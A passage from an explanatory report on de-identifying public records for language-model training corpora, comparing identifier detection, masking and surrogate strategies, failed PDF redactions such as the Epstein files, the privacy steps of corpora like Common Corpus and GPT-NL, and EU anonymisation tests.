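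Vīksna and Skadiņa tested three tools on EU court documents in English, Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian. A tool hosted by the European Commission and one from the EU project MAPA found only about 30% of the marked details. Both found only slightly more in English, so most of the shortfall had little to do with language. They missed whole categories, including nationalities, sums of money and the case numbers that lead directly to the original document. The researchers had fine-tuned their own tool on similar documents and given it patterns for Baltic identity numbers. It found 93% to 94% of the details in all four languages, with a precision of about 78%. For comparison, they cite 2008 tests by Neamatullah and colleagues in which people searching medical records by hand found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers.

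The Baltic result suggests that software can work well in a small language once someone has marked enough local examples. On the TAB cases, which came from a different court, the same tool found 95% of the masked text overall but only 83% of the direct identifiers.

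## Deleting, masking or replacing identifiers

After finding an identifier, a corpus builder has to decide what to put in its place. The choice affects how much a model can learn from the text and how easily a reader can spot the identifiers that the search missed. Here are two sentences from item 7, slightly shortened:

> Doreen Haskett, 12 Quarry Lane, Low Fenning, asks for a permit to build a wheelchair ramp. Mrs Haskett, a retired ferry pilot, says her husband lost the use of his legs in the harbour accident last October.

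Suppose the software found Mrs Haskett's full address and both mentions of her name, but missed her old job and the accident. The first five treatments in the table change only what the software found.

| Treatment | The passage afterwards |
|---|---|
| Deletion | ", asks for a permit to build a wheelchair ramp. , a retired ferry pilot, says her husband lost the use of his legs in the harbour accident last October." |
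| Asterisks | "\*\*\*, \*\*\*, asks for a permit to build a wheelchair ramp. \*\*\*, a retired ferry pilot, says her husband lost…" |
| Category labels | "NAME, ADDRESS, asks for a permit to build a wheelchair ramp. NAME, a retired ferry pilot, says her husband lost…" |
| Consistent pseudonyms | "NAME-1, ADDRESS-1, asks for a permit to build a wheelchair ramp. NAME-1, a retired ferry pilot, says her husband lost…" |
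| Realistic surrogates | "Edith Marlow, 8 Tanner Street, Upper Wick, asks for a permit to build a wheelchair ramp. Mrs Marlow, a retired ferry pilot, says her husband lost…" |
| Generalisation | "A resident of the district asks for a permit to build a wheelchair ramp. The resident, a retired transport worker, says her husband lost the use of his legs in an accident last year." |
| Rewriting by a language model | "The committee considers a request for a wheelchair ramp from a household that includes a wheelchair user." |
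| Dropping the document | Nothing remains |

### Blanks and labels

Deleting a name can leave a sentence without a subject. A model trained on thousands of such sentences may learn to write that way, and it can't learn that minutes introduce an applicant by name and address. Asterisks show where something is missing, but not whether it was a person, a street or a date. Campos and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own minutes. A builder should use the same number of asterisks every time, because using one per letter would reveal the length of the name.

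With category labels, the model can learn that the applicant's name comes first and the address second. If it later drafts a letter containing "NAME", a simple program can fill in the right name. But the labels don't distinguish between people. In the full item, "NAME asks for a permit" and "NAME objects" could refer to the same person or to two different people.

Former colleagues would recognise the Hasketts in all three versions from the job and the accident. These treatments also make missed names easy to spot. If the software had missed "Mrs Haskett" in the second sentence, it would be the only private name on a page of labels, and readers would know it was real. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* describes removing identifiers, whether or not labels replace them, as common but easy to exploit, because anyone can find the missed names by reading. The study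 found a similar weakness in word embeddings (lists of numbers representing how words are used) built from such text.

### Keeping track of who is who

Consistent pseudonyms prevent the applicant from appearing to object to his own request. NAME-1 asks for the ramp and NAME-2 objects, so a model can follow each person through the document. To number people correctly, software has to link "Mr Silva", "the applicant" and "he" to the same person, a task called coreference resolution. Matching identical words would fail to connect "Mr Silva" with "João Silva", and might treat two brothers who share the surname as one person.

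LIAAD's *SpanBERT-Coreference* (2026) does this for Portuguese council minutes, in four steps:

1. The recogniser that LIAAD trained on council minutes marks and categorises the personal details.
2. The coreference model turns each marked passage into a list of numbers representing its first and last words, its most important words and its length.
3. It scores each pair of passages, i and j, as m(i) + m(j) + a(i, j). Here m rates how likely a passage is to be a genuine mention of something, and a rates how well the two passages fit together, taking account of the distance between them.
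4. It links pairs in the same category whose score is above a threshold. If one mention links to a second and the second to a third, all three get the same label.

In LIAAD's example, NAME-1 replaces both a man's full name in one sentence and a shorter form of it in the next, and ADMIN-1 replaces the file number in both sentences.

The model never links a name to a position, so it can connect "Mr Silva" with "João Silva" but not with "the applicant". It can connect "he" only if the recogniser marked the pronoun as a name. This does little harm when "the applicant" stays in the text, because a reader can work out who that is, but it matters more when the builder masks job titles too. If K. Maddox is the case officer, the name would become NAME-3 and "the case officer" would become POSITION-1, as if they were two people.

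The model scored 87.4% on CoNLL F1, the average of three standard measures of coreference. On another measure, LEA, its precision was only 64.8% and its recall 88.2%, which suggests that it merges separate people or things more often than it splits one into two. Merging the Hasketts would attribute the injury to the wrong spouse, while splitting Mrs Haskett into two people would make the request for the ramp and the explanation of why she needs it appear to come from different women. LIAAD warns that the model may miss links between mentions more than 5,000 tokens apart, and the average set of minutes in the collection is longer than that. The 61 training documents contained 259 groups of linked names but only two groups of linked family relationships.

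Consistent pseudonyms also help anyone trying to identify NAME-1, because they link everything the minutes contain about her, including the ramp, the old job, the accident and perhaps a complaint about parking in item 11. If the builder uses the same pseudonym for her across the whole corpus, it also links the minutes to the compensation ruling and the gazette notice about her late sister. Numbering people afresh in each document prevents links between documents. This makes little difference to a model that drafts letters, but a researcher who follows applicants from year to year would lose a great deal.

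A single missed mention can also undo the protection of all the others. If "Mrs Haskett" is left in once beside "NAME-1", a reader can attach her name to everything about NAME-1. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* points out the same weakness in systems that always give a person the same invented name. It proposes choosing replacements with a Markov chain, a random process in which each choice depends on the one before, so that a person's invented name can change between mentions. A real name then stands out less, but the model would be trained on text in which people's names change halfway through a paragraph.

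### Hiding missed names among invented ones

Replacing names with realistic surrogates makes any missed names harder to spot, a technique researchers call hiding in plain sight. Suppose a recogniser finds 950 of the 1,000 private names in a corpus. If the builder replaces those 950 with labels, the 50 private names still visible are all real. With surrogates, the 50 real names are mixed with 950 invented ones, so a reader who can't tell them apart has a 5% chance of picking a real one.

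Replacing identifiers with surrogates works only if the surrogates fit the text around them. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, present a system for Dutch hospital reports that uses mostly Dutch names, with a smaller share of foreign ones to resemble real patients. A real Dutch name that the system missed would stand out among English surrogates. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a system that matches the gender of the original name but not its ethnicity, and picks addresses at random, so a careful reader might notice that a person's invented name doesn't fit the rest of their record.

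#### The Dutch reader study

Builtjes and colleagues tested whether people could find the identifiers that their system had missed. In 980 test reports, the system had found about 98.5% of the identifiers but missed at least one in 50 reports. The team mixed these 50 with another 50 that the system had cleaned completely. Five native Dutch speakers (three clinical researchers and two radiology residents) then marked anything they thought was a real identifier.

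One author had judged beforehand that only unrecognisable fragments, such as a single digit from a date, remained in 32 of the faulty reports. That left 21 leaked items in 18 reports. The best reader found three (14.3%), and one reader found none. The five readers together found only five items, including part of a surname and a first name that appeared twice. Each reader also wrongly marked between 24 and 55 passages as leaks.

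The 100 reports contained 1,039 surrogates and 21 real identifiers. A reader who could spot every identifier but had to guess which were real would be right about 2% of the time (21 in 1,060). The readers were right at most 8.3% of the time, which is statistically consistent with guessing.

With so few leaked items, the 95% confidence interval for the best reader is wide, running from 3.0% to 36.3%. The study also used clinical text, and its readers had only the reports to work from. Someone reading Starrow's minutes could look up every name, and Mrs Haskett's neighbours would recognise hers immediately. Builtjes and colleagues call the link between their results and the real risk of identification an open question.

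Inconsistent replacement can also expose a missed name. In "Edith Marlow asks for a permit. Mrs Haskett says her husband lost the use of his legs", the change of surname suggests that one of the two is real. A builder who uses surrogates therefore needs good coreference resolution or must accept some incoherence in the text.

#### What surrogates do to the text

Text with surrogates still consists of ordinary sentences, so a model trained on it can learn almost everything about how minutes work. Deußer and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced the identifiers in Swedish medical records before training a language model on them. The model did as well, or nearly as well, on later tasks as one trained on the original records. It was built to analyse text, so the test is weaker evidence about models that write.

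Mistakes are harder to notice with surrogates than with labels. The recogniser in the Swedish compulsory-care project wrongly marked "Wernicke-Korsakoff" in "Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome" as a person's name. With labels, a reader would see "NAME syndrome" and suspect an error, but a surrogate would create a plausible name for an illness that doesn't exist. Such mistakes were rare in the Dutch system, where only 1.6% of the marked passages had no overlap with a real identifier.

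The Dutch software can also return a list that matches each original identifier to its surrogate, with its position in the text. Keeping the list helps with correcting errors, but it leaves the corpus only pseudonymised.

#### When the invented name belongs to somebody

A real person may share the surrogate name Edith Marlow. If she lives near Starrow, the corpus now contains a false account of her husband's injury, and a model may repeat it. In a record of a fine for dumping rubble, a real person with the surrogate name would be wrongly identified as the offender. Labels avoid this risk, which is the best argument for using them in criminal rulings and other records that could damage someone's reputation.

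A builder can reduce the risk that a replacement name points to a real person by combining common first names with common surnames, because a name shared by thousands of people doesn't identify any one of them. Checking the replacements against a local directory would help too. Using house numbers beyond the end of a real street prevents an invented address from being someone's home, but anyone with a map can then tell which addresses are false, and so which ones are real. A notice that the names are invented would warn people who download the corpus, but not necessarily users of a model trained on it.

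### Saying less

Generalisation replaces a detail with a broader one that is still true. If the minute had given Mrs Haskett's age as 71, the builder could have replaced it with "70 to 79". A model can still learn why the committee acted and what kind of person applied. How much a reader can infer depends on how many people fit the description. "A retired ferry pilot" may fit one person in Low Fenning, while "a retired transport worker" may fit perhaps 40 in the district. One method in Deußer and colleagues' survey masks the riskiest words one at a time until the text reaches a chosen level of k-anonymity, meaning that each person is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others.

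It is hard to know how many people fit a description, since few builders have a list of Starrow's retired transport workers. Overlapping age bands can also reveal a narrower range than either band alone. If one record gives Mrs Haskett's age as 70 to 79 and another as 65 to 74, a reader with both knows that she is between 70 and 74. A corpus should therefore use the same bands throughout.

Deußer and colleagues describe a method in which a language model suggests truthful but vaguer replacements for each sensitive phrase. The software then simulates attempts to infer the hidden details and chooses the most informative replacement that resists them.

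Other systems have the model rewrite the whole passage, which can remove clues that no recogniser marks. According to the survey, models generally keep the text fluent but are less reliable at removing all identifying details and at treating the same person consistently. Some systems replace private attributes with false ones, so that Mrs Haskett might become a retired teacher. This misleads anyone looking for her, but it also puts false statements into text that resembles an official record.

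Rewriting may also damage what made the record worth collecting. If "recommends approval" becomes "approves", a case officer appears to have taken the committee's decision. A model trained on rewritten minutes also learns the style of the language model that rewrote them, instead of the council style the developer wanted.

Dropping the document protects the people in it best, since the model learns nothing from it and recipients of the corpus never receive it. This makes sense for badly scanned pages on which no recogniser works well, and for closed family cases. But dropping many documents distorts the corpus. If a builder drops every item that mentions a health condition, the training data will contain hardly any council decisions about wheelchair ramps. And if only item 7 is missing from a published set of minutes, a curious reader can tell which item to look up on Starrow's website.

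### Redaction that fails in the file

Courts or councils black out the names in many public records before the records reach the corpus builder. These redactions may fail even when they look complete on screen.

A PDF stores letters and shapes as separate drawing instructions, so a black rectangle drawn over "Doreen Haskett" hides the letters but leaves them in the file. Proper redaction software deletes them. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) tested 11 popular redaction tools and found that two left the text in place. They also surveyed millions of public documents and found more than 6,000 redactions with the text still underneath.

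Names can also remain elsewhere in the file. A scanned page often has an invisible layer of searchable text, and covering a name in the image may not remove it from that layer. Metadata, such as the title or author, may contain a name. *A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025) explains that PDF software can also save changes by adding them to the end of the file, which leaves earlier versions intact.

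Even after the letters of a name are removed, the space they occupied can narrow down what they were. In most fonts an "m" is wider than an "i", so only some names fit a given gap. Some software also shifts the remaining letters slightly, by amounts that depend partly on the removed letters. Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical document made in Microsoft Word leaks about 13 bits of information about a hidden surname, enough to pick one candidate out of roughly 8,000 (2¹³). Turning the page into an image reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. Guessing is much easier with a short list of candidates, such as the residents of Quarry Lane.

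Courts still encounter these failures. *Dangers of digital redaction in the age of AI* (Gardner, 2026) describes an Australian judgment from August 2026 about a man without a lawyer who could read "hidden text" in documents the other side had redacted. The other side argued that it could no longer get a fair trial and asked the court to halt the case permanently.

#### The Epstein files

The largest recent case involves the US Justice Department's records about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Epstein Files Transparency Act of November 2025 required the department to publish them while protecting the victims. The department released most of the files, more than three million pages, in December 2025 and January 2026.

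In December, reporters found that they could recover blacked-out text from some Epstein documents by copying and pasting it. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* concluded that officials had apparently drawn black boxes without using the redaction tool. Wyatt examined the PDFs published on 19 December and found their redactions sound. The faulty documents he traced were older court exhibits that the Justice Department had published separately, though many readers thought the fault was in the new release.

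The release at the end of January exposed victims. Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026), in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*, report that the department withdrew several thousand documents and other items after lawyers said that poor redactions had harmed nearly 100 victims. Journalists found names that officials had hidden in one copy of a document but left visible in another. Double-clicking some redactions revealed the text underneath. The department blamed "technical or human error".

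A senior official put the errors at 0.001% of the material, or about 30 pages in three million. That is hard to reconcile with the thousands of missed redactions the lawyers described, or with the number of documents withdrawn. The lawyers said the department's task had been to redact the names of known victims, but a list of names was not enough. Michigan Public (2026) reports that victims and their lawyers kept supplying further identifiers, including nicknames, email addresses and relatives' names, which the department then had to search for.

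DW's July investigation, *Epstein files* (2026), found dozens of files still online with details that could identify victims, witnesses and informants. In one transcript, someone had removed a victim's name from every page except the last, where a lawyer thanked her. DW also compared an early archive with the files it had downloaded by mid-February and found that more than 500,000 files had disappeared from the department's website between the two. Anyone who copied the site in the first days could still have them.

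In November, the Republican-led House Oversight Committee published a report criticising the department for "deficient redactions" that exposed victims. According to Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026), the committee blamed the speed of the review, and its report also covered complaints that the names of alleged accomplices had been hidden. The department's inspector general had opened an audit in April.

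#### How text extraction restores hidden words

Software that prepares PDFs for training usually reads the letters stored in the file and ignores the shapes drawn over them. If a council has covered Mrs Haskett's name with a black box, the extracted text may still begin "Doreen Haskett, 12 Quarry Lane", with no sign that anyone meant to hide it. A clerk who checked the page on screen would have seen nothing wrong. The developer's staff, who handle millions of files, are unlikely to compare each page with its extracted text, so a name hidden from ordinary readers of the website may end up in the training data.

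Extracting text from a PDF can reveal more than the page shows, but it also discards the exact positions of letters, so people who receive only the plain text can't use those positions to work out a hidden name. However, one tool that Bland and colleagues tested replaced each hidden letter with a space, and a row of spaces could survive extraction and reveal the length of the name. Some builders may want to publish the original PDFs alongside the corpus for transparency, but this would bring back all the files' weaknesses.

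A builder can catch much of the hidden text by converting each page to an image, running OCR on it and comparing the result with the text extracted from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text may lie under a box or in an invisible layer. OCR errors will cause false alarms, and reading every page twice takes a lot of computing time, so a builder might start with pages that contain large black rectangles. Inspecting the files with more than one program is also worthwhile. When Wyatt ran two common tools on the same 4,085 PDFs, they reported different format versions for most of them, because one had ignored changes saved at the end of the file.

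## What published training corpora have removed

Four teams that built large collections of public records describe their privacy steps in enough detail to compare. Common Corpus (Langlais and colleagues) is the largest, with about two trillion tokens in many languages. Its government section holds 407 billion tokens of legal, administrative and financial documents. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 154.6 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. Newspapers and cultural works, most of them old, make up 82% of that collection, which also includes court decisions, parliamentary papers and procurement notices.

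The other two corpora rely more heavily on public records. GPT-NL is a Dutch-English language model that the research organisation TNO is building with government money. Van Oort and colleagues released the public part of its training text, in which about 23 billion of the 36 billion Dutch tokens come from councils, courts, parliament and government publications. In Greece, ministries, municipalities and other agencies must publish their decisions on the Diavgeia platform. Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) turned just over a million of these decisions into text for *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight*.

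In the table, "not listed" means that the builders do not mention names among the details they removed. They may still have removed some.

| Corpus | Size | Public-record content | What the builders removed | Names | Replacement | Check reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | 407 billion tokens of legal, administrative and financial documents | Phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers, IP addresses, web addresses | Not listed | Invented, realistic values | Software recognised 85% of texts with a phone number |
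| German Commons | 154.6 billion tokens | 3.0 billion tokens of legal text, 3.6 billion of political text, 0.1 billion of procurement notices | The same types, and credit card numbers | Not listed | One fixed value for each type | 0.08% of text removed at the licence and privacy step |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, plus other languages and code | 14.1 billion tokens of council documents, over 750,000 court rulings, government announcements | Names, addresses, contact details, identity and account numbers | Removed for people who are not public figures | Invented values | 100 documents read: some wrong replacements, no misses |
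| Diavgeia corpus | 1,061,438 decisions, about 1.5 billion tokens | All of it | Nothing | Kept | None | Not applicable |

### Contact details without names

Item 7 of Starrow's minutes contains no phone number, email address, bank account or web address. The steps listed for Common Corpus and German Commons would therefore leave it unchanged, including Mrs Haskett's name and address and her husband's injury. Both teams used Presidio, which can also mark people's names, so the tool did not limit them to contact details.

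Even phone numbers were hard to detect because they come in so many formats. Presidio's default settings recognised only 55% to 60% of the texts in Common Corpus that contained one. Langlais and colleagues raised this to 85% by adding their own patterns, leaving about 15% undetected.

The two teams chose opposite kinds of replacement. Langlais and colleagues inserted realistic values because they worried that deletions or labels would make a model worse at handling real contact details. As with invented names, these values help hide some of the real details the team missed. But an invented number may belong to a stranger, and a model may give it out.

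Gienapp and colleagues replace each type of personal data with a single value and publish the list of values. Every email address becomes the same address at an example domain, and every credit card number becomes a test number that no customer holds. The replacement phone number has the correct format but cannot reach anyone. These values harm nobody, and users of the corpus can search for them and substitute others. The drawback is that any phone number in the text other than the replacement is probably real.

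Gienapp and colleagues report that their sources contained only traces of personal information, and that the final step, which filtered for licences and privacy, removed 0.08% of the text. That figure is poor evidence about privacy because replacing one phone number with another hardly changes the amount of text. The team's statistics show that almost all of the roughly 57,000 documents removed at this step came from The Stack, a collection of files from software repositories, presumably because their licences were not open enough. A filter that detects only contact details would also miss the names of people in a court ruling.

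The team admits elsewhere that its privacy protection is limited and calls the changes "surface-level". But according to the datasheet, a standard form that describes a dataset to its users, personally identifiable information "has been systematically removed". A developer who reads only the datasheet could easily conclude that the names have been removed.

Gienapp and colleagues also argue that the age of the text and its origin in public records reduce the possible harm. Age is a good reason for a newspaper from 1850 but a weaker one for the corpus's roughly 36,000 criminal decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Those date from the 20th century, and someone convicted in 1990 may well be alive. The point about public records is a milder form of the argument that the records are already public.

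#### What the publisher hid first

The corpus's filter does not look for names, so whether those criminal decisions name anyone depends on the court that published them. German courts usually shorten or remove the names of private parties before publication. Dutch courts replace them with labels such as "suspect" or "victim". American court filings normally keep adults' names. If a builder runs the same light filter over rulings from all three countries, people in the American rulings will be much less protected.

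In 2022, Peter Henderson and colleagues released the Pile of Law, a 256-gigabyte collection of mostly American legal and administrative text. They argued that AI developers could borrow the rules that courts and agencies had already worked out about what to hide. For example, some people in published American immigration decisions appear under pseudonyms, so the team trained a model to predict from the surrounding paragraph whether a person should have one. This approach can hide an asylum seeker's name and leave a judge's in place, which removing a fixed list of contact details cannot do.

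#### Directions back to the original

Common Corpus replaces web addresses in the text but keeps the source address of most documents in the metadata. German Commons keeps each document's identifier from the dataset it came from. Users need this information to check licences and trace errors, but even if a set of minutes were perfectly cleaned, anyone could use it to find the version that names everybody. Common Corpus also includes more than 1.36 million original PDFs of financial documents, and cleaning the extracted text does not change the PDFs.

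Some corpora also reuse text from others. Gienapp and colleagues started from the German part of Common Corpus, and the GPT-NL team took six of its collections. Both teams cleaned the text again, but a name remains if neither they nor the builders of Common Corpus looked for it.

#### Similar choices elsewhere

Other developers have also focused on contact details. The Common Pile's developers used pattern matching to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses and replace them with labels. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss national model released in 2025, did much the same with email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in a corpus drawn mostly from the web.

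Published comparisons of corpora cover licences more than privacy. Langlais and colleagues rate eight corpora, including the Common Pile and KL3M, on whether they cover several subjects, go beyond web crawls, include several languages and use open data, but not on privacy. A developer choosing between these corpora would have to look up each one's privacy measures separately.

The sizes of KL3M and the Common Pile are uncertain. Langlais and colleagues report 1.2 trillion tokens for KL3M and one trillion for the Common Pile, while Gienapp and colleagues report 1.35 trillion and about two trillion. KL3M consists mostly of American federal documents, so unless its builders removed the names, it contains whatever names the agencies and courts left in.

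### How GPT-NL replaces names

TNO's engineers went further. De Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues (2025), in *System Architecture Document*, promise that their software anonymises or removes the details of "non-public individuals". This happens after other programs have tidied the text and dropped documents that are badly garbled or in unwanted languages. The process has four main parts:

1. PrivateAI, a commercial recogniser, searches the text for names, organisations, addresses, contact details, and numbers such as those of passports and bank accounts. It runs on the Dutch supercomputer that the project uses, so the raw records do not go to an outside service.
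2. The software checks whether a name belongs to a public figure, using lists that the operator supplies.
3. PrivateAI puts a marker in place of each detail to be hidden, and TNO's own program then replaces every marker with an invented value. The operator chooses Dutch or British values to suit the main language of the collection.
4. The program records the type and position of what it found.

For item 7, this should produce an invented applicant, address and neighbour. The harbour accident fits none of the types the engineers name, so it would probably stay.

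The public-figure lists raise the problem of roles again, because the software has no list by default and whoever runs it must decide who counts as public. A list of national politicians would not include Councillor Birtles, so the corpus would attribute his motion to a councillor who does not exist. If Paul Wray shared his name with a famous footballer on the list, his objection might stay under his real name.

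When generating text from Wikidata, a public database of facts, Van Oort and colleagues used a different test and dropped entries about people who had no Wikipedia page. This rule is easy to apply and protects most private people. But it treats everyone with a page as a public figure, including people who have one only because they were victims of a notorious crime.

#### What TNO still holds

The software saves the full output of every stage, so engineers can trace a mistake, repeat one step without starting again, or recover a document that a filter wrongly discarded. TNO therefore also has the text from before the names were replaced. As long as it keeps that text, the cleaned corpus is only pseudonymised in TNO's hands, even if nobody who downloads it can restore a name.

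The record of positions needs similar care. Anyone who had it could tell which names were invented, and so could recognize any remaining private name as a real one that TNO had missed. TNO can use the record to check its work, but publishing it with the text would undo much of the benefit of realistic replacements.

#### Duplicates and invented names

The same document can appear in several of GPT-NL's collections, because van Oort and colleagues removed duplicates only within each one. They say the collections of council documents, other government documents and official announcements are likely to overlap. These duplicates could reveal which names are real. Suppose the Starrow minute appears twice and the software chooses new names each time. A reader who finds "Edith Marlow" in one copy where the other has "Joan Pell" knows that both names are invented. If "Mrs Haskett" appears in both,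 it is probably a real name that the software missed.

Replacing names can also make duplicates within a collection harder to find. GPT-NL's software replaces names first, then looks for duplicates by comparing the overlapping five-word sequences in each pair of documents. A 500-word list of grants with 20 two-word names spread through it has 496 of these sequences. Each name affects six, so replacing all the names would change 120. If two copies of the list received different replacement names, they would share 376 of their 616 distinct sequences, or about 61%.

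To save time, the software compares numerical fingerprints of the sequences instead of the sequences themselves. It uses 14 groups of eight fingerprints and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group. Each fingerprint matches with a probability of about 0.61, so the chance of catching this pair is:

1 − (1 − 0.61⁸)¹⁴ ≈ 0.24

The software would always catch the pair if the copies were still identical. A builder can avoid the problem by removing duplicates before replacing names. Most documents contain fewer names than a list of grants, so the effect would usually be smaller.

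#### What the project demonstrates

Van Oort and colleagues checked the replacements by hand in 100 documents and found no missed details, though they warn that a sample this small can't rule them out. They also assess each collection's risks, including the chance that it contains personal information. They can reject a collection, and they generally plan to repeat risky ones less often during training than safe ones.

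The project has produced a working model. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) reports that several early customers were testing the first versions on local infrastructure in February. The model did not have to learn Dutch from public records alone, because the full training text also includes about 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners. TNO does not publish that portion.

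### A million Greek decisions

Antoniou and colleagues say that their corpus contains personal names and that they removed nothing because the records are publicly available. Under EU law, public availability alone is not a sufficient reason, although research exceptions may apply to universities. The decisions include appointments and approvals for hiring and travel, and more than 16,000 decisions come from the national social security institution.

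A better defence is that Diavgeia exists so that people can see who received public contracts and jobs. Antoniou and colleagues tested a system that searches the decisions and answers questions from what it finds, as a first step towards a chatbot for citizens. Such a system needs the names of contractors and officials. But the team also offers the corpus for training language models, and a model that learns the style of Greek decisions needs the names much less. The team could have published one version with names for searching and another without them for training.

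The team took the text straight from the PDFs because this was much faster than OCR, but this method can recover words hidden under a black box. If a Greek office covered someone's name that way, the corpus may contain it, and the team could not justify keeping it by saying the office had made it public.

The size of the corpus is also unclear. The published statistics give a total of about 1.5 billion tokens, but the published average of 5,456 tokens per decision implies a total of about 5.8 billion. Estimating how long it would take to clean the corpus would require a new token count.

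#### Separating the template from the case

Another part of the Greek project suggests a way to train a model on these records with fewer personal details. Greek decisions repeat a lot of standard wording, such as references to laws and lists of procedures. Antoniou and colleagues built a tool that finds documents with similar meanings and uses a language model to separate the standard wording from case-specific details.

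The team tested the tool on 100 pairs of documents that people had judged to share a template. For each pair, the tool swapped the case-specific parts, and the team measured how closely the results matched the originals. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the rebuilt documents differed from the originals by about 1% on average. The standard wording the tool identified made up about 76% of a document on average, though the share varied widely.

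If those figures hold more generally, a model could learn most of the language of a Greek decision from text that has little to do with any particular person. A developer could then add invented cases to show how the template and the details fit together. But the team designed the tool to make decisions easier to read and did not measure how often names appear in the text it marks as standard wording, so a developer would have to test that before relying on the tool.

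### Whether the reasons for leaving names in hold up

One possible reason for removing phone numbers but not names is that finding phone numbers with patterns takes much less computing than finding names with a recogniser. In a sample configuration for GPT-NL, de Oliveira Filho and colleagues allow four hours on a graphics processor for masking personal details, but only 20 minutes on ordinary processors for tidying the text.

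Labelling a corpus takes less computation than training a model on it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while labelling takes about two. Langlais and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on Common Corpus, which takes about 7.2 billion operations per token. OpenAI's Privacy Filter uses 50 million parameters at a time and would need about 0.1 billion operations per token, or 1/72 as many. The recogniser that LIAAD trained on Portuguese council minutes is larger and would need about a sixth as many as training.

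These are rough estimates, and small models often use the hardware less efficiently. Privacy Filter also came out after Common Corpus and does badly on names in several languages. The cost argument was therefore stronger in 2025 than it is now. It is still reasonable for a small university team that publishes a dataset without training a model, but a company with the money to train a model on court rulings can also afford to search them for names.

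False alarms are a more convincing reason for leaving names in, at least in a mixed corpus. A phone number is nearly always a contact detail, but a name may belong to a novelist, a law or a street. Common Corpus includes millions of old books, and replacing the names in them would damage the text and protect hardly anyone. This reason is weaker for a collection of benefit decisions, where most of the names might belong to private people.

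Builders can apply different rules to different parts of a corpus. Common Corpus and German Commons label each document with the collection it belongs to, so their builders could search for names only in collections where private people are likely to appear. Legal and political text makes up only about 4% of German Commons, so searching only that part would leave the novels unchanged and take roughly 96% less computing. The GPT-NL team already adjusts its quality filters for each collection.

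The remaining worry is that a model will lose facts about public figures. How much this matters depends on the model's purpose. Van Oort and colleagues want GPT-NL to interpret documents that users or databases supply, and do not expect it to store much knowledge. For such a model, replacing a real name in old council minutes with an invented one does little harm. A general chatbot needs to know who the prime minister is, but it can learn that from encyclopaedias and newspapers.

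Local facts are harder to replace. Council minutes may be the only text that records how Councillor Birtles voted on the ramp, and a corpus that gives his vote to an invented councillor is useless for studying local politics. Researchers who want to link votes to representatives, as the CitiLink-Minutes team does, need the names of elected officials but not the name of a private person like Mrs Haskett.

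## Re-identifying people from redacted records

Software like GPT-NL's would give Mrs Haskett an invented name and address, but anyone who remembers the harbour accident could still recognise her. Identifying a person in a de-identified text is called re-identification. It often depends on linkage, or matching details in one source with details in another. Linkage is unusually easy with public records, because other public sources often describe the same events.

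### Three tests of anonymity

In 2014, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities, proposed three tests of anonymity: whether someone could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about that person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which later replaced the group, revises the tests in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation on the draft ends on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* matches the tests' new names to the old ones, and William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* summarises the linkage test.

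| 2014 name | 2026 name | Data passes if | How a redacted Starrow record could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singling out | No Record Isolation | No combination of details in it belongs to just one person | Only one applicant is a retired ferry pilot whose husband lost the use of his legs |
| Linkability | No Linkage | Nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same person elsewhere | A compensation ruling describes the same accident and injury |
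| Inference | No Inference | Nobody can draw a conclusion from it that is both specific and meaningful | "The council writes off the rent arrears of all six tenants of Mill House" |

Under the draft, a record means everything in the data known to relate to one person. If a builder uses the same pseudonym for Mrs Haskett throughout a corpus, her record includes every document in which it appears, and a larger record is more likely to be unique. Almost any paragraph about someone contains a unique combination of details, so ordinary text will usually fail the first test. If it does, the EDPB then asks whether the unique record, alone or with linked data, lets someone distinguish the person from others and treat them differently.

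In the inference test, a conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights or interests and if it depends on the data being tested, not on general knowledge. If a corpus shows that Starrow approves nearly every wheelchair ramp, a reader can guess that next year's applicant will get one, but that guess comes from a general pattern. In contrast, anyone who knows a tenant at Mill House learns from the sentence about it that the tenant owed rent. When the reasoning is hard to trace, the draft suggests producing the data again without the person's records. If the same conclusion still follows, it did not come from those records.

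The draft sets a strict standard for large collections. A re-identification method can count as successful even if it identifies only one person in the dataset, and a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal data counts as personal unless the holder treats the parts separately. Antoniou and colleagues' million Greek decisions would be very unlikely to qualify as anonymous as a whole, even with every name removed.

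A builder also cannot solve the problem of re-identification with a licence that forbids it, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban like a legal one. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. It lists colleagues and neighbours among the possible re-identifiers, since they may know a great deal about the person even if they know very little about computers.

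### Counting the candidates

One way to measure the risk of singling someone out is k-anonymity, which requires each person in a dataset to share their combination of indirect identifiers with at least k − 1 others. Someone who knows a person's identifiers then has at least k candidates, so a random guess is right at most one time in k.

Suppose a town has 6,000 adults, half of them women, living in eight parishes of equal size. A redacted ruling describes a woman from one of these parishes who drives lorries, as 0.5% of the town's adults do. If the three traits are independent, the expected number of people who fit is:

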